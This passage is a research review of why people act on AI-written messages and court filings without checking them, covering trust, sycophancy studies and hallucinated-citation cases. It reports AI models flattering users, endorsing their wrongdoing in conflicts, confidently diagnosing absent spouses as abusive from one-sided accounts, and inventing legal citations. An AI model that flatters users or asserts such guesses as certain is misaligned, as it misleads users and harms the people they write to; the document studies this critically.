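Fluent writing could also stop people from noticing that they need to check. About half of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they checked answers selectively, and one said they checked only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it misses errors that sound right, such as an invented court case with a plausible name and date.

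People's sense that an answer is wrong may not be a good guide to when to check it. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered 67% of questions correctly when the AI was right and 25% when it was wrong. Yet they were less confident, asked more follow-up questions and spent longer when the AI was right, probably because the correct answers were counterintuitive and people questioned what surprised them. Inconsistent explanations also made people less confident, but no more accurate.

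There is fairly good evidence that explanations make people accept wrong answers. The evidence that fluency itself is responsible is less direct, because a persuasive explanation adds arguments as well as fluency. To separate the two, researchers would have to change how well the text is written while keeping the arguments the same.

### The cost of a check

Checking also takes much more time and effort than asking. A chatbot can write a message in ten seconds, while a friend who knows the sender and the recipient may not reply until the evening. A second opinion on a treatment can take weeks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people relied more on an AI when its output was harder to check. Effort is therefore one of the better-supported explanations, although the size of the effect surely depends on the task. Even someone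 who doubts an answer may decide that it isn't worth an hour of checking.

Checking can get harder as people use AI more. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what an AI produced and then came to rely on it more. One student used AI for parts of a project they had never worked on, and it changed so much at once that they couldn't tell whether it was on the right track. Another had an error they couldn't work out, and solved it by getting a new model to explain it, but still depended on AI to know what had gone wrong. Some students also felt ashamed of their reliance, which the researchers think gave them less reason to end it.

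These accounts come from interviews and focus groups, so they can't show how common the pattern is. But the mechanism is plausible well beyond programming. Someone who lets an AI handle a legal dispute for three months will know less about their own case than if they had written the letters themselves, and will find the next letter harder to judge.

### Trust without a track record

Recent experiments suggest that people's trust in chatbots is high from the beginning. This differs from a common explanation, in which people come to trust an AI after a run of correct answers and stop checking just before it makes a serious mistake. Complacency about automation is often thought to develop in this way.

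In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser before answering again. In different conditions, an AI adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. People relied heavily on the AI in the early conversations, and relied on it less only once they had evidence that it was wrong. Their trust did not build gradually as they saw the helpful AI give good advice.

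People evidently couldn't work out whether the AI was reliable just by talking to it, and needed evidence from outside the conversation. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each discussion, people followed the consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

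A good record still has some effect. In a further experiment with feedback, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a history of correct answers helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. Five conversations are also too few to show the effects of a year of daily use, so complacency could still develop on top of the initial trust.

These results probably apply most strongly to decisions where feedback is slow or ambiguous. A programmer often finds out within a minute that code doesn't run. But someone who sends an AI-written apology and gets no reply can't tell whether the wording was wrong or the other person was never going to forgive them, so they may trust the same assistant just as much with the next apology.

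People also differ in how much they trust AI. Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't prove that trust was the cause. When participants were both paid for accuracy and given immediate feedback, they rejected about twice as many of the AI's wrong answers, which suggests that their reliance on AI can change.

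### Time pressure

The evidence that time pressure makes people accept bad advice is weak. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question and others as long as they liked. The time limit clearly put people under pressure, cutting correct answers on questions without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. But participants with the limit consulted the chatbot slightly less often than those without it (on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%).

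An analysis of all three experiments gives a somewhat different result. Under time pressure, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without time pressure. But they were also about 8 points more likely to reject the chatbot's answer and still get the question wrong, so total rejections fell only from about 24% to about 20%. Time pressure seems mainly to have made people worse at finding the correct answer, and only slightly more likely to accept the chatbot's.

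Laboratory results may understate the effect in ordinary life, because these participants could review an answer only by thinking about it. Most independent reviews require another person or source, and a deadline can leave no time to consult either.

### Authority, attachment, dependency and vulnerability

Participants in the experiments mostly have no existing relationship with the AI and answer questions that have little personal significance. Sharma and colleagues rated Claude conversations for four "amplifying factors", which concern people's relationship with the AI and their own circumstances. Authority projection means treating the AI as a superior or definitive guide, as in "you know better than me". Attachment is a strong emotional bond with the AI, such as treating it as a close friend or romantic partner. Reliance and dependency means needing the AI in order to function well in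 daily life. Vulnerability covers distressing circumstances such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or social isolation.

Among conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential, the share with actualized distortion, where there were signs that harm had followed, rose with the severity of each of these factors. The link was strongest for authority projection and attachment. As with the topic figures from the same study, this share combines distorted beliefs with distorted actions.

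This correlation could arise even if the factors don't cause anyone to skip a check. Someone going through a divorce is likely to be vulnerable, to ask for a lot of advice, and to face many decisions they could regret whether or not they used AI. The action could also come before the factors, since a message that ends a relationship can leave its sender distressed and more dependent on the chatbot. Someone who thinks of Claude as a close friend is probably also more likely to come back and voice the regret that the study counts. Finally, the same AI model rated both the factors and the outcome from the same transcript, so signs of distress could have influenced both ratings.

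People who attribute knowledge or intelligence to an AI may rely on it more, but the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also cautions that this doesn't establish that the attribution makes them accept its advice.

In most of the conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, users seem to have asked the AI for direction rather than been pushed into acting. Sharma and colleagues estimate that users very commonly made requests such as "what should I do" and "write this for me", then accepted the result with replies like "perfect". The AI usually supplied a complete script or made the decision, and less often gave direct commands. Users rarely pushed back, although they did so more often than users who had asked the AI for moral verdicts. These estimates are approximate because they come from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

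This suggests that many people have given up judging the advice before they see it. Someone who asks to be told exactly what to text is trying to hand over the decision, and checking the answer would mean taking it back. The AI's manner may still matter. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. In an exploratory analysis of the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues also found that people were more likely to follow a chatbot's advice if it had flattered them. Neither team varied the flattery to test its effect.

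## What goes wrong when people send messages an AI wrote?

When people use AI to write to partners and relatives about a quarrel, trouble probably arises partly because the AI has only the sender's account and tends to agree with it. In experiments, this agreement makes people surer that they are right and less willing to apologise. People also think less of a sender when they know the sender used AI for a personal message, although they rarely suspect it unless told.

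### The messages people regretted

Many of the ready-to-send scripts that Sharma and colleagues found were for personal relationships. In one severe group of conversations, the AI wrote nearly every message to a romantic interest over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It chose the emojis, estimated the odds of success and told users to "wait 3-4 hours" before replying. Users sent the text with little or no change and immediately asked for the next instruction.

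Most conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential stayed at about the same level from one request to the next, rather than building up to bigger decisions. One script may lead to a request for another, because someone who has sent words they would not have chosen may not know how to continue when the reply comes, and the AI is the obvious place to ask.

The roughly fifty regretted messages in the cluster were about dating, breakups, arguments between partners and family confrontations. Some recipients blocked or rejected the sender, and some quarrels got worse. Senders described crying and blaming themselves. Some regretted ignoring their own judgment ("I should have listened to my own intuition"), while others blamed the AI ("you made me do stupid things"). One said it had felt "like playing someone else's game".

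All of this, including the quotations, comes from a machine-written summary that doesn't include any of the messages or the number of senders who were blocked. It also can't show that the AI's wording caused the outcome, since an ex-partner who has already left may block the sender regardless of the wording. People also regret many messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparison group of self-written messages.

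### One side of the story

An AI that drafts a message to someone's husband has only the user's account of him. In one group of conversations about marital conflict, Claude used such one-sided accounts to diagnose spouses as abusive or manipulative, with phrases like "100% certain". Some of those spouses may well have been abusive, but Claude had no way to verify this. When users added context in the spouse's favour, Claude typically treated it as a sign that the users were minimising abuse.

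The AI also has to guess what the other person thinks and feels. Other people's mental states were the most common subject of reality distortion potential in the study. In another group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emoji choices and the timing of texts as proof that someone was in love with the user, and rarely suggested asking that person. A well-written message that assumes love or malice can still be badly wrong for the person who receives it.

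Advice based on a one-sided account doesn't have to be one-sided. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, despite having only the writer's version. Given the same posts, the 11 AI models they tested endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

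Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, meaning that a model excessively affirms users and their actions. On a set of everyday requests for advice, the models also affirmed people's actions far more often than human advisers did. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its own models but has not disappeared.

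The same researchers then ran three experiments that varied the flattery directly. In the first two, participants imagined being the person whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat with an AI set up to be either flattering or critical. The table gives the effect of flattery compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

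| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair here means things like apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where willingness to repair fell by about 10%, compared with 28% and 21% for the imagined ones. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a reliable difference to these results.

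Flattery also changed what people wrote. In their letters to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. This may be partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants wrote these letters themselves, so writing your own message doesn't fully protect you if the AI has already persuaded you that you did nothing wrong.

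The experiments have no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The results for real conflicts are harder to interpret because nobody had established who was at fault, and a participant who had been treated badly might have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured only intentions and letters, not what happened to any relationship.

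### How recipients react

Even a message that gets the facts and feelings right can lose its effect if the recipient knows that an AI helped to write it. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people imagined receiving a message from a friend, John, after a neighbourhood event. Half saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of it. All the participants then rated John's warmth, which covered traits such as kindness and trustworthiness, on a scale of 1 to 7.

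| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly hurt John when he apologised or gave thanks. The small increases for boasts and blame could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 wrote all the messages, including the unlabelled ones, so the wording was the same and only people's beliefs about who wrote it differed. AI-written apologies evidently seem warm enough to readers who don't know an AI wrote them.

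A smaller experiment by the same team, with 119 people, helps to explain this. Participants rated how likely a warm person, and how likely a cold person, would be to write as John had. Dividing the first rating by the sum of the two gives a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the message is no evidence either way. His apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. So when told that AI had helped, people stopped treating the apology as evidence that John was warm, but they did not take the AI's help as proof that he was cold. This is still a serious loss, because much of the purpose of an apology is to show that the sender cares.

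When asked why John had used AI, people most often said that he needed help finding the right words. Very few thought he didn't care. But *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found harsher judgments in six studies with 3,935 British participants. Participants judged people who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows to be less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. This held even when the user finished the text themselves, had good reasons for using AI and was open about it. Participants were much less critical of using AI to write code or plan a schedule.

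Participants in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) gave similar reasons for marking down texts they had at first found compelling. One, judging a letter of encouragement, said, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice".

Most recipients never see a label, though. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email from an imagined sender. They told some participants that the sender had written it, others that AI had generated it, others that either was possible, and the rest nothing. Participants who were told that AI had generated the email thought much less of the sender. But those who were told nothing formed almost the same impression as those who were told the sender had written it, even though 46% of participants had used AI to write messages themselves in the previous two weeks.

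People may have become more suspicious since that experiment. The participants also had only an imagined sender, with no familiar style to compare the message against, whereas someone's wife has read years of that person's messages. Close relatives and partners probably notice an unfamiliar voice more often than these participants did, but neither Khadpe's team nor Zhu and Molnar tested this.

A sender who hides that an AI wrote the message also risks being found out. In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins describes a widely shared Reddit post by a newlywed who felt deeply hurt when she discovered that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. Even if the recipient never finds out, the sender may still feel that the message wasn't theirs.

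### When help makes a message better

Some people write worse messages without AI. They may be writing in a second language, too frightened to raise a subject, or so angry that their own draft would do more harm than the AI's. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which people replied to others who were seeking emotional support. Those who got AI suggestions as they wrote expressed more empathy, especially if they had found this difficult at first, and there was no sign of overreliance in the trial.

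The kind of help also matters to recipients. Zhu and Molnar cite an earlier experiment by Glikson and Asscher, in which people were less willing to forgive someone who had used AI to write an apology. The effect was smaller when the AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar. Users seem to make a similar distinction. *SpeakSoftly* (2026), which presents an AI tool for couples in conflict, summarises research showing that people like help with confidence and wording in arguments but strongly oppose an AI that replies for them.

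Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on communicating with others. The participants were happy to let AI write polite messages at work. With friends, partners and family, they mostly wanted it to analyse the situation and suggest an approach, and then wrote the message themselves because the AI's wording sounded "machine-like". Many said this calmed them down and made them more considerate.

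One of them, a blind man, had been heartbroken when his parents refused to let him attend his grandfather's funeral, because he believed they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they were afraid the grief would overwhelm him and worried about his safety in a crowd. He became more willing to talk to them, and says it brought the family closer. The AI was guessing what other people thought, as it did for users who believed that a glance meant love. But this guess was generous to his parents and led him to talk to them, which gave him a chance to check it.

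The interviewees also valued AI because it seemed neutral, while friends tend to take your side. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this trust is risky. Flattery had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often called flattering models "fair" or "honest". But the human advisers in that study were mostly strangers on the internet, so the study doesn't show that AI is more biased than a loyal friend.

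Most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees said they would see a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort, and one almost cried with happiness on learning that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. This seems to contradict the British studies, but all the interviewees used AI this way themselves, and most were thinking more of advice than of finished text. About half said that AI had made little or no difference to their relationships. One wondered whether the articulate person she became with AI's help was really her.

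### Drafting help or delegation?

Sharma and colleagues distinguish drafting help from delegation mainly by who decides what the message will say. In their rating schema, asking the AI whether to send a finished message now is a mild case, and having it write something personal with little input is a moderate one.

Detailed instructions don't always count as input in this sense. In one group of conversations rated "moderate", people had Claude write complete news articles. They specified the format, supplied source material and listed phrases to avoid, but contributed nothing to the writing and accepted the articles as finished. Likewise, someone who asks for a text to an ex-partner that is "warm but firm, under 100 words" specifies the tone and length but says almost nothing about what they want to happen.

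By this standard, someone who writes a clumsy paragraph in their second language and asks an AI to correct it is still sending their own message. Someone who sends a well-written apology from an AI may be delegating if they never decided what they were sorry for.

### Checking one message

Suppose Maya's sister Ruth cancels dinner two hours beforehand, for the third time this year. Maya is furious. She tells an AI that Ruth obviously doesn't care about her and asks for a message that will make Ruth understand. It writes:

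> I've noticed a pattern of you cancelling on me, and it's clear I'm not a priority for you. I need to protect my peace, so I'm stepping back from this relationship until you can take accountability.

The draft has no obvious mistakes. To judge it, Maya needs something to compare it with, such as her old messages, a note of what she wanted before she asked, or the opinion of a cousin who knows them both. She could use these to answer five questions.

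1. **Which parts does she know, and which is she guessing?** Ruth's texts confirm the three cancellations. They also show that Ruth's son was ill on two of those days, which Maya hadn't told the AI. "I'm not a priority for you" is a guess, and now looks like a poor one.
2. **What does she want to happen next?** Her note says that she wants an apology and a new date for dinner. The draft asks for neither and cuts off contact.
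3. **How would Ruth describe the same evening?** The cousin may know, and can say so even if Maya won't like the answer.
4. **Does it sound like her?** Maya has never told Ruth that she needs to protect her peace. Ruth may wonder who wrote it, or think that Maya has been rehearsing this for months.
5. **Could she defend every sentence if Ruth phoned at once?** Ruth would probably ask what she is supposed to take accountability for, and Maya would need an answer of her own.

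Asking the AI whether its draft is fair would add little, because it still has only Maya's first account. After checking, she might write:

> I was really upset that you cancelled tonight. It's the third time this year and I miss you. Is Sam ill again? Can we find another day?

The second message is better only because it fits what Maya wants. If her note had said that she had decided, after years of this, to stop seeing her sister, the second message would misrepresent her and the AI's draft would be much closer to the truth.

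## What goes wrong when people file documents an AI wrote?

The most common problem with AI-written court filings is that the AI made up cases or quotations and nobody looked them up before filing. By late November 2026, one researcher had found 2,334 court decisions about such filings. Opening the cited cases would have caught most of these errors, but in some well-documented examples the reviewers checked only the grammar or left a colleague to check the law. Courts hold the person who signs a document responsible for it, and they tend to be more lenient when that person promptly admits the mistake.

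Court filings are the best-documented cases of people acting on AI output without reviewing it, because judges record what was filed, who failed to check it and the consequences. The errors are mostly factual, so they count as action distortion only in the wider sense of the term.

The brief with six invented cases, mentioned earlier, was filed in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in New York. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and at first stood by the cases when challenged. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of decisions about such filings, records that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge named on an invented opinion.

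### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he wanted to know whether hallucinations, which are facts or sources that an AI invents, were really a problem for courts.

A filing enters the database only if someone notices the error, a judge discusses it in more than a passing reference, and Charlotin finds the decision through referrals, targeted searches or software. The judge must also have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some cases where nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

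The database therefore misses every invented case that nobody noticed, and probably many that the parties corrected before a judge wrote about them. It covers the United States best because American court records are easier to get. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". The cases he can find are indeed a tiny share of all litigation, but nobody knows how many others went undetected.

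*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) uses US figures taken from the database on 27 July 2026. There were 11 cases in 2023 and 37 in 2024, and the number then rose steeply.

| US cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| By people representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| By lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| With a fine or other payment | 97 | 58 |
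| With a referral to a disciplinary body | 59 | 21 |

Most of the people involved had no lawyer. They have the most to gain from AI, since many can't afford a lawyer, but they rarely have access to the paid databases lawyers use to look up cases.

Vaquill, which sells legal data and so has an interest in the subject, counted 587 US cases involving lawyers in a copy of the database from 12 October 2026. Only 158 list a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. In most of the 587 cases, nobody recorded which AI tool the lawyer had used. ChatGPT is the most common of the tools recorded, but products sold specifically to lawyers also appear.

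Britain has far fewer recorded cases. A barrister's tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### What the AI gets wrong

Invented cases are the best-known error in AI-written documents and the easiest to catch. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors found in real filings into five kinds, each of which requires a different check.

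| Error | Example | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A citation to "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | Looking up the citation |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | A reference for *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Looking it up and comparing the names |
| The page is wrong | A point from page 514 cited to page 511 | Turning to the page |
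| The quotation isn't in the case | A sentence about courts' power to "police themselves", attributed to a Supreme Court decision | Searching the decision for the words |
| The case doesn't support the point | A decision cited for a rule about defamation that it never discusses | Reading the decision |

Liu and colleagues also gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up every case they cited. Early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of citations wrong, a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o got 1.23% wrong, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong. These figures include only the first two kinds of error in the table, so the full error rates must be higher. They also don't cover models from 2026, which may be much better.

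Even a low error rate matters when a document contains many citations. If each citation has the same independent chance *r* of being wrong, a document with ten citations has at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰. This is about 12% at the GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, though, which would lower the share of affected documents.

AI products that search a legal database before they answer also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products.

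### Several lawyers and no check

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama detailed how five bad citations got into two motions. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prisons. Dunn's lawyers, from the firm Butler Snow, wanted permission to question Johnson under oath. The motion was routine, since the two sides disagreed only about when to hold the questioning.

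1. William Cranford drafted the motion and sent it to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford.
2. Reeves searched ChatGPT for cases to support one of the arguments and added the results to the draft. He didn't look them up in Westlaw, a legal database, or in the federal court records. Either search would have exposed the problem.
3. Cranford got the draft back with the new citations marked as changes. He checked them for typing and grammar mistakes only, and later told the judge that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added. This was the second chance to catch the error, and the marked changes showed him exactly where to look.
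4. Lunsford, whose name was also on the motion, didn't read it because he was busy with other work.
5. Cranford signed and filed the motion on 7 May 2025.

Five days later he filed another motion with another citation from ChatGPT. This time Reeves had returned his additions as plain text, which made them harder to spot. Lunsford did review this motion, but the citation stayed in.

Johnson's lawyers noticed within days. One citation was to a 2021 decision called *Kelley v. City of Birmingham*, but the only case they could find with that name was from 1939 and concerned a traffic offence. Judge Anna Manasco searched for the citations herself and couldn't find them either.

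Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license lawyers. She released the firm and two other lawyers whose names had appeared on the motions. According to Legal AI Governance, an online tracker of such cases, Butler Snow's policy had required written approval for AI use and independent verification of the results since June 2023. Reeves admitted that he knew the firm restricted AI use and had not complied. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* quotes Manasco as saying that the firm had "acted reasonably" in trying to prevent the misconduct.

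More people handled the motion than handle most AI-written documents, but this didn't help because neither Cranford nor Lunsford saw it as his job to open the cases that Reeves had added. Cranford's habit of not checking was understandable, since a junior lawyer who checks a partner's research may seem to be questioning the partner's competence. But it meant that the citations from the most senior people got the least scrutiny.

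### A motion by someone without a lawyer

Daniel Jaiyong An, who was representing himself in a dispute with the company Archblock, used AI to write a motion asking the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) to make the company hand over evidence. The motion cited a decision called *Terramar* for the court's "broad discretion in resolving discovery disputes" (discovery is the exchange of evidence before trial). *Terramar* is a real case, but it concerned a motion to dismiss, not discovery. Other authorities cited in the motion didn't exist.

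The company's lawyers noticed, and Vice Chancellor Lori Will asked An about it. The law firm Morris James (2025) reports that he admitted using AI but insisted, wrongly, that he had confirmed every citation and that the motion was broadly right about the law. Will denied the motion because of the false citations. A later *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* required An to certify any further use of AI in the case.

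It isn't clear what An did to confirm his citations. If he had searched for them by name, he would have found *Terramar* and might honestly have believed that the citation was fine. To catch that error, he needed to open the decision and look for the word "discovery", which takes a few minutes and doesn't require legal training. A search by name would have been enough to catch the authorities that didn't exist, so he either didn't search for those or trusted a source that was also wrong, such as the AI.

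### A firm with a policy and a training programme

The same judge later dealt with a much better-equipped filer. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) explains that she had taken on part of a dispute over advance payment of legal fees to hear objections to a magistrate's report. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes how the plaintiffs' brief came to contain invented quotations.

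Richard Rollo, the lawyer who signed the brief, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of an AI search tool that the firm had not yet approved for general use. He used the tool to help draft and condense the arguments. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to check anything an AI produced, and over 200 staff had taken a course on AI ethics. But Rollo left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to review the citations, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

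Unlike the Alabama motions, this brief went through a citation check, but the errors remained. Rollo at first blamed an oversight by the paralegal. The cited cases were real, which probably made the errors harder to spot, since a reviewer who confirmed only that each case existed would have found nothing wrong. To find the errors, someone had to look for the quoted words in the decisions and check whether the decisions supported the argument.

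The firm had another chance to do this in January 2026, when the other side pointed out the invented quotations. The next day Rollo acknowledged the use of AI and filed a correction, but it only removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 himself, though his clients won the fee dispute. She spared the firm because of its policy and training, and spared Rollo a course because he already taught the subject there.

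### Official and commissioned reports

Outside court, there is usually no opponent with a reason to look up every source, so false references in a report may go unnoticed for months or permanently. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report on the country's welfare compliance system. A University of Sydney academic had noticed that the report cited research that didn't exist. Hale reported in June 2026, in *A major KPMG report on AI*, that another large consulting firm had published a report on AI that was full of AI hallucinations.

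Public bodies have also relied on such material in court. A blog post, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales. She cited an invented case to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. If so, she may not have chosen to use AI. People who think they are only searching the internet probably have even less reason to check what they find.

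The US Justice Department's own investigators looked into a government lawyer who had filed a document with invented quotations. Brinsa reports that when the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer said he had filed a draft by mistake and didn't mention AI. The investigators concluded that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court.

A document can also be improper even if nothing in it is invented. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 cases that year with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible, to get the longest sentence. A victim statement is meant to tell the court, in the person's own words, how a crime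 has affected them. To catch this problem, the officer would have had to ask the mother whether the statement said what she meant, because looking up facts would not have revealed it. Maya likewise had to compare the AI's draft with what she wanted from her sister.

The Court of Appeal refused the offender's request to challenge his four-year sentence, but its judges said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The officer was taken off frontline duty.

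### The person who signs is responsible

Courts have been able to apply existing rules to AI-written documents. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its contents, whether a junior colleague, a research service or a chatbot wrote it. In US federal trial courts, the main rule is Rule 11, which requires people to stop and think before making a factual or legal claim.

*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) describes how the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a special rule that would have made everyone certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. The court asked for comments, and many of the judges, professors and lawyers who replied said the existing rules already covered this. The court dropped the proposal and put a reminder on its website instead.

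Elrod told this history in the case of a lawyer who had filed an appeal brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. One of the quotations supposedly came from the other side's brief. The appeal was about whether a colleague at the lawyer's firm deserved a fine for failing to investigate a client's claims before suing. Elrod wrote that if ignorance of AI's risks had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so", and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

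The duty doesn't depend on Rule 11 alone. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Manasco held in the Alabama case that Rule 11 doesn't apply to motions about discovery, but she still punished the lawyers. Buying a specialised tool doesn't transfer the responsibility to its maker either. Vaquill cites a 2026 appeals decision in which a lawyer had used an AI product from Thomson Reuters, a major legal publisher, and the judges warned that even such products risk errors.

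Judges don't treat everyone who signs a filing the same way, though. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke the rules of professional conduct. The judge fined two of them but spared the third, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it. People without lawyers are also responsible for what they file, and Elrod cites one who had to pay the costs of responding to his invented citations. But Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges have mostly avoided large fines for non-lawyers.

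Clients can also suffer, though they usually sign nothing. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the case with the $110,204 payment, the judge permanently dismissed a woman's claim against her brothers. LexBlog reports that he saw persuasive evidence that she had written the offending briefs herself. It also reports that her lawyer's doctor blamed a serious illness for the lawyer's poor judgment. But some lawyers still win because they were right about the law, Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Rollo's clients are an example.

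Some judges now also expect opposing lawyers to look up citations. The ABA Journal quotes a Minnesota court that found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's invented cases. This gives each filing a second independent review, but someone who never chose to use AI has to do it.

### How courts treat apology and regret

Lawyers who file invented cases nearly always express regret, but usually only after someone else has noticed and when they hope to avoid punishment. Their regret is therefore weaker evidence of what they think than a private remark to a chatbot. Judges seem to give more weight to what a lawyer does next, such as telling the court where the errors came from and correcting all of them.

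In the Fifth Circuit case, the lawyer first said she had relied on public versions of the cases and didn't mention AI. The judges searched several of the databases she named and couldn't find the false quotations. They concluded she had misled them, and said they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. In another appeals case that Vaquill describes, *Lnu v. Blanche*, the judges said much the same and suspended the lawyers from practising before the court for six months.

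An incomplete correction can make things worse. Rollo's correction removed only the quotation marks. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, and the judge called this a cover-up. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which a brief that admitted "a serious error" contained more invented cases. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in total.

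In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) examined 100 recent US cases involving lawyers to see whether honesty made a difference. Serious consequences, such as fines or suspension, were much less common when lawyers had promptly admitted the error, and more common when they had blamed others or given misleading explanations. This doesn't prove that the admissions led to leniency, since lawyers who own up at once may have made smaller mistakes or have cleaner records. Nearly all the lawyers who made the most serious errors faced serious consequences anyway.

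Reeves and Cranford both accepted responsibility in the Alabama case, and Reeves offered to teach law students about the risks of AI. Manasco still removed them from the case. She chose not to suspend them from practising in her court, but she credited an independent investigation that their firm had commissioned, not their apologies.

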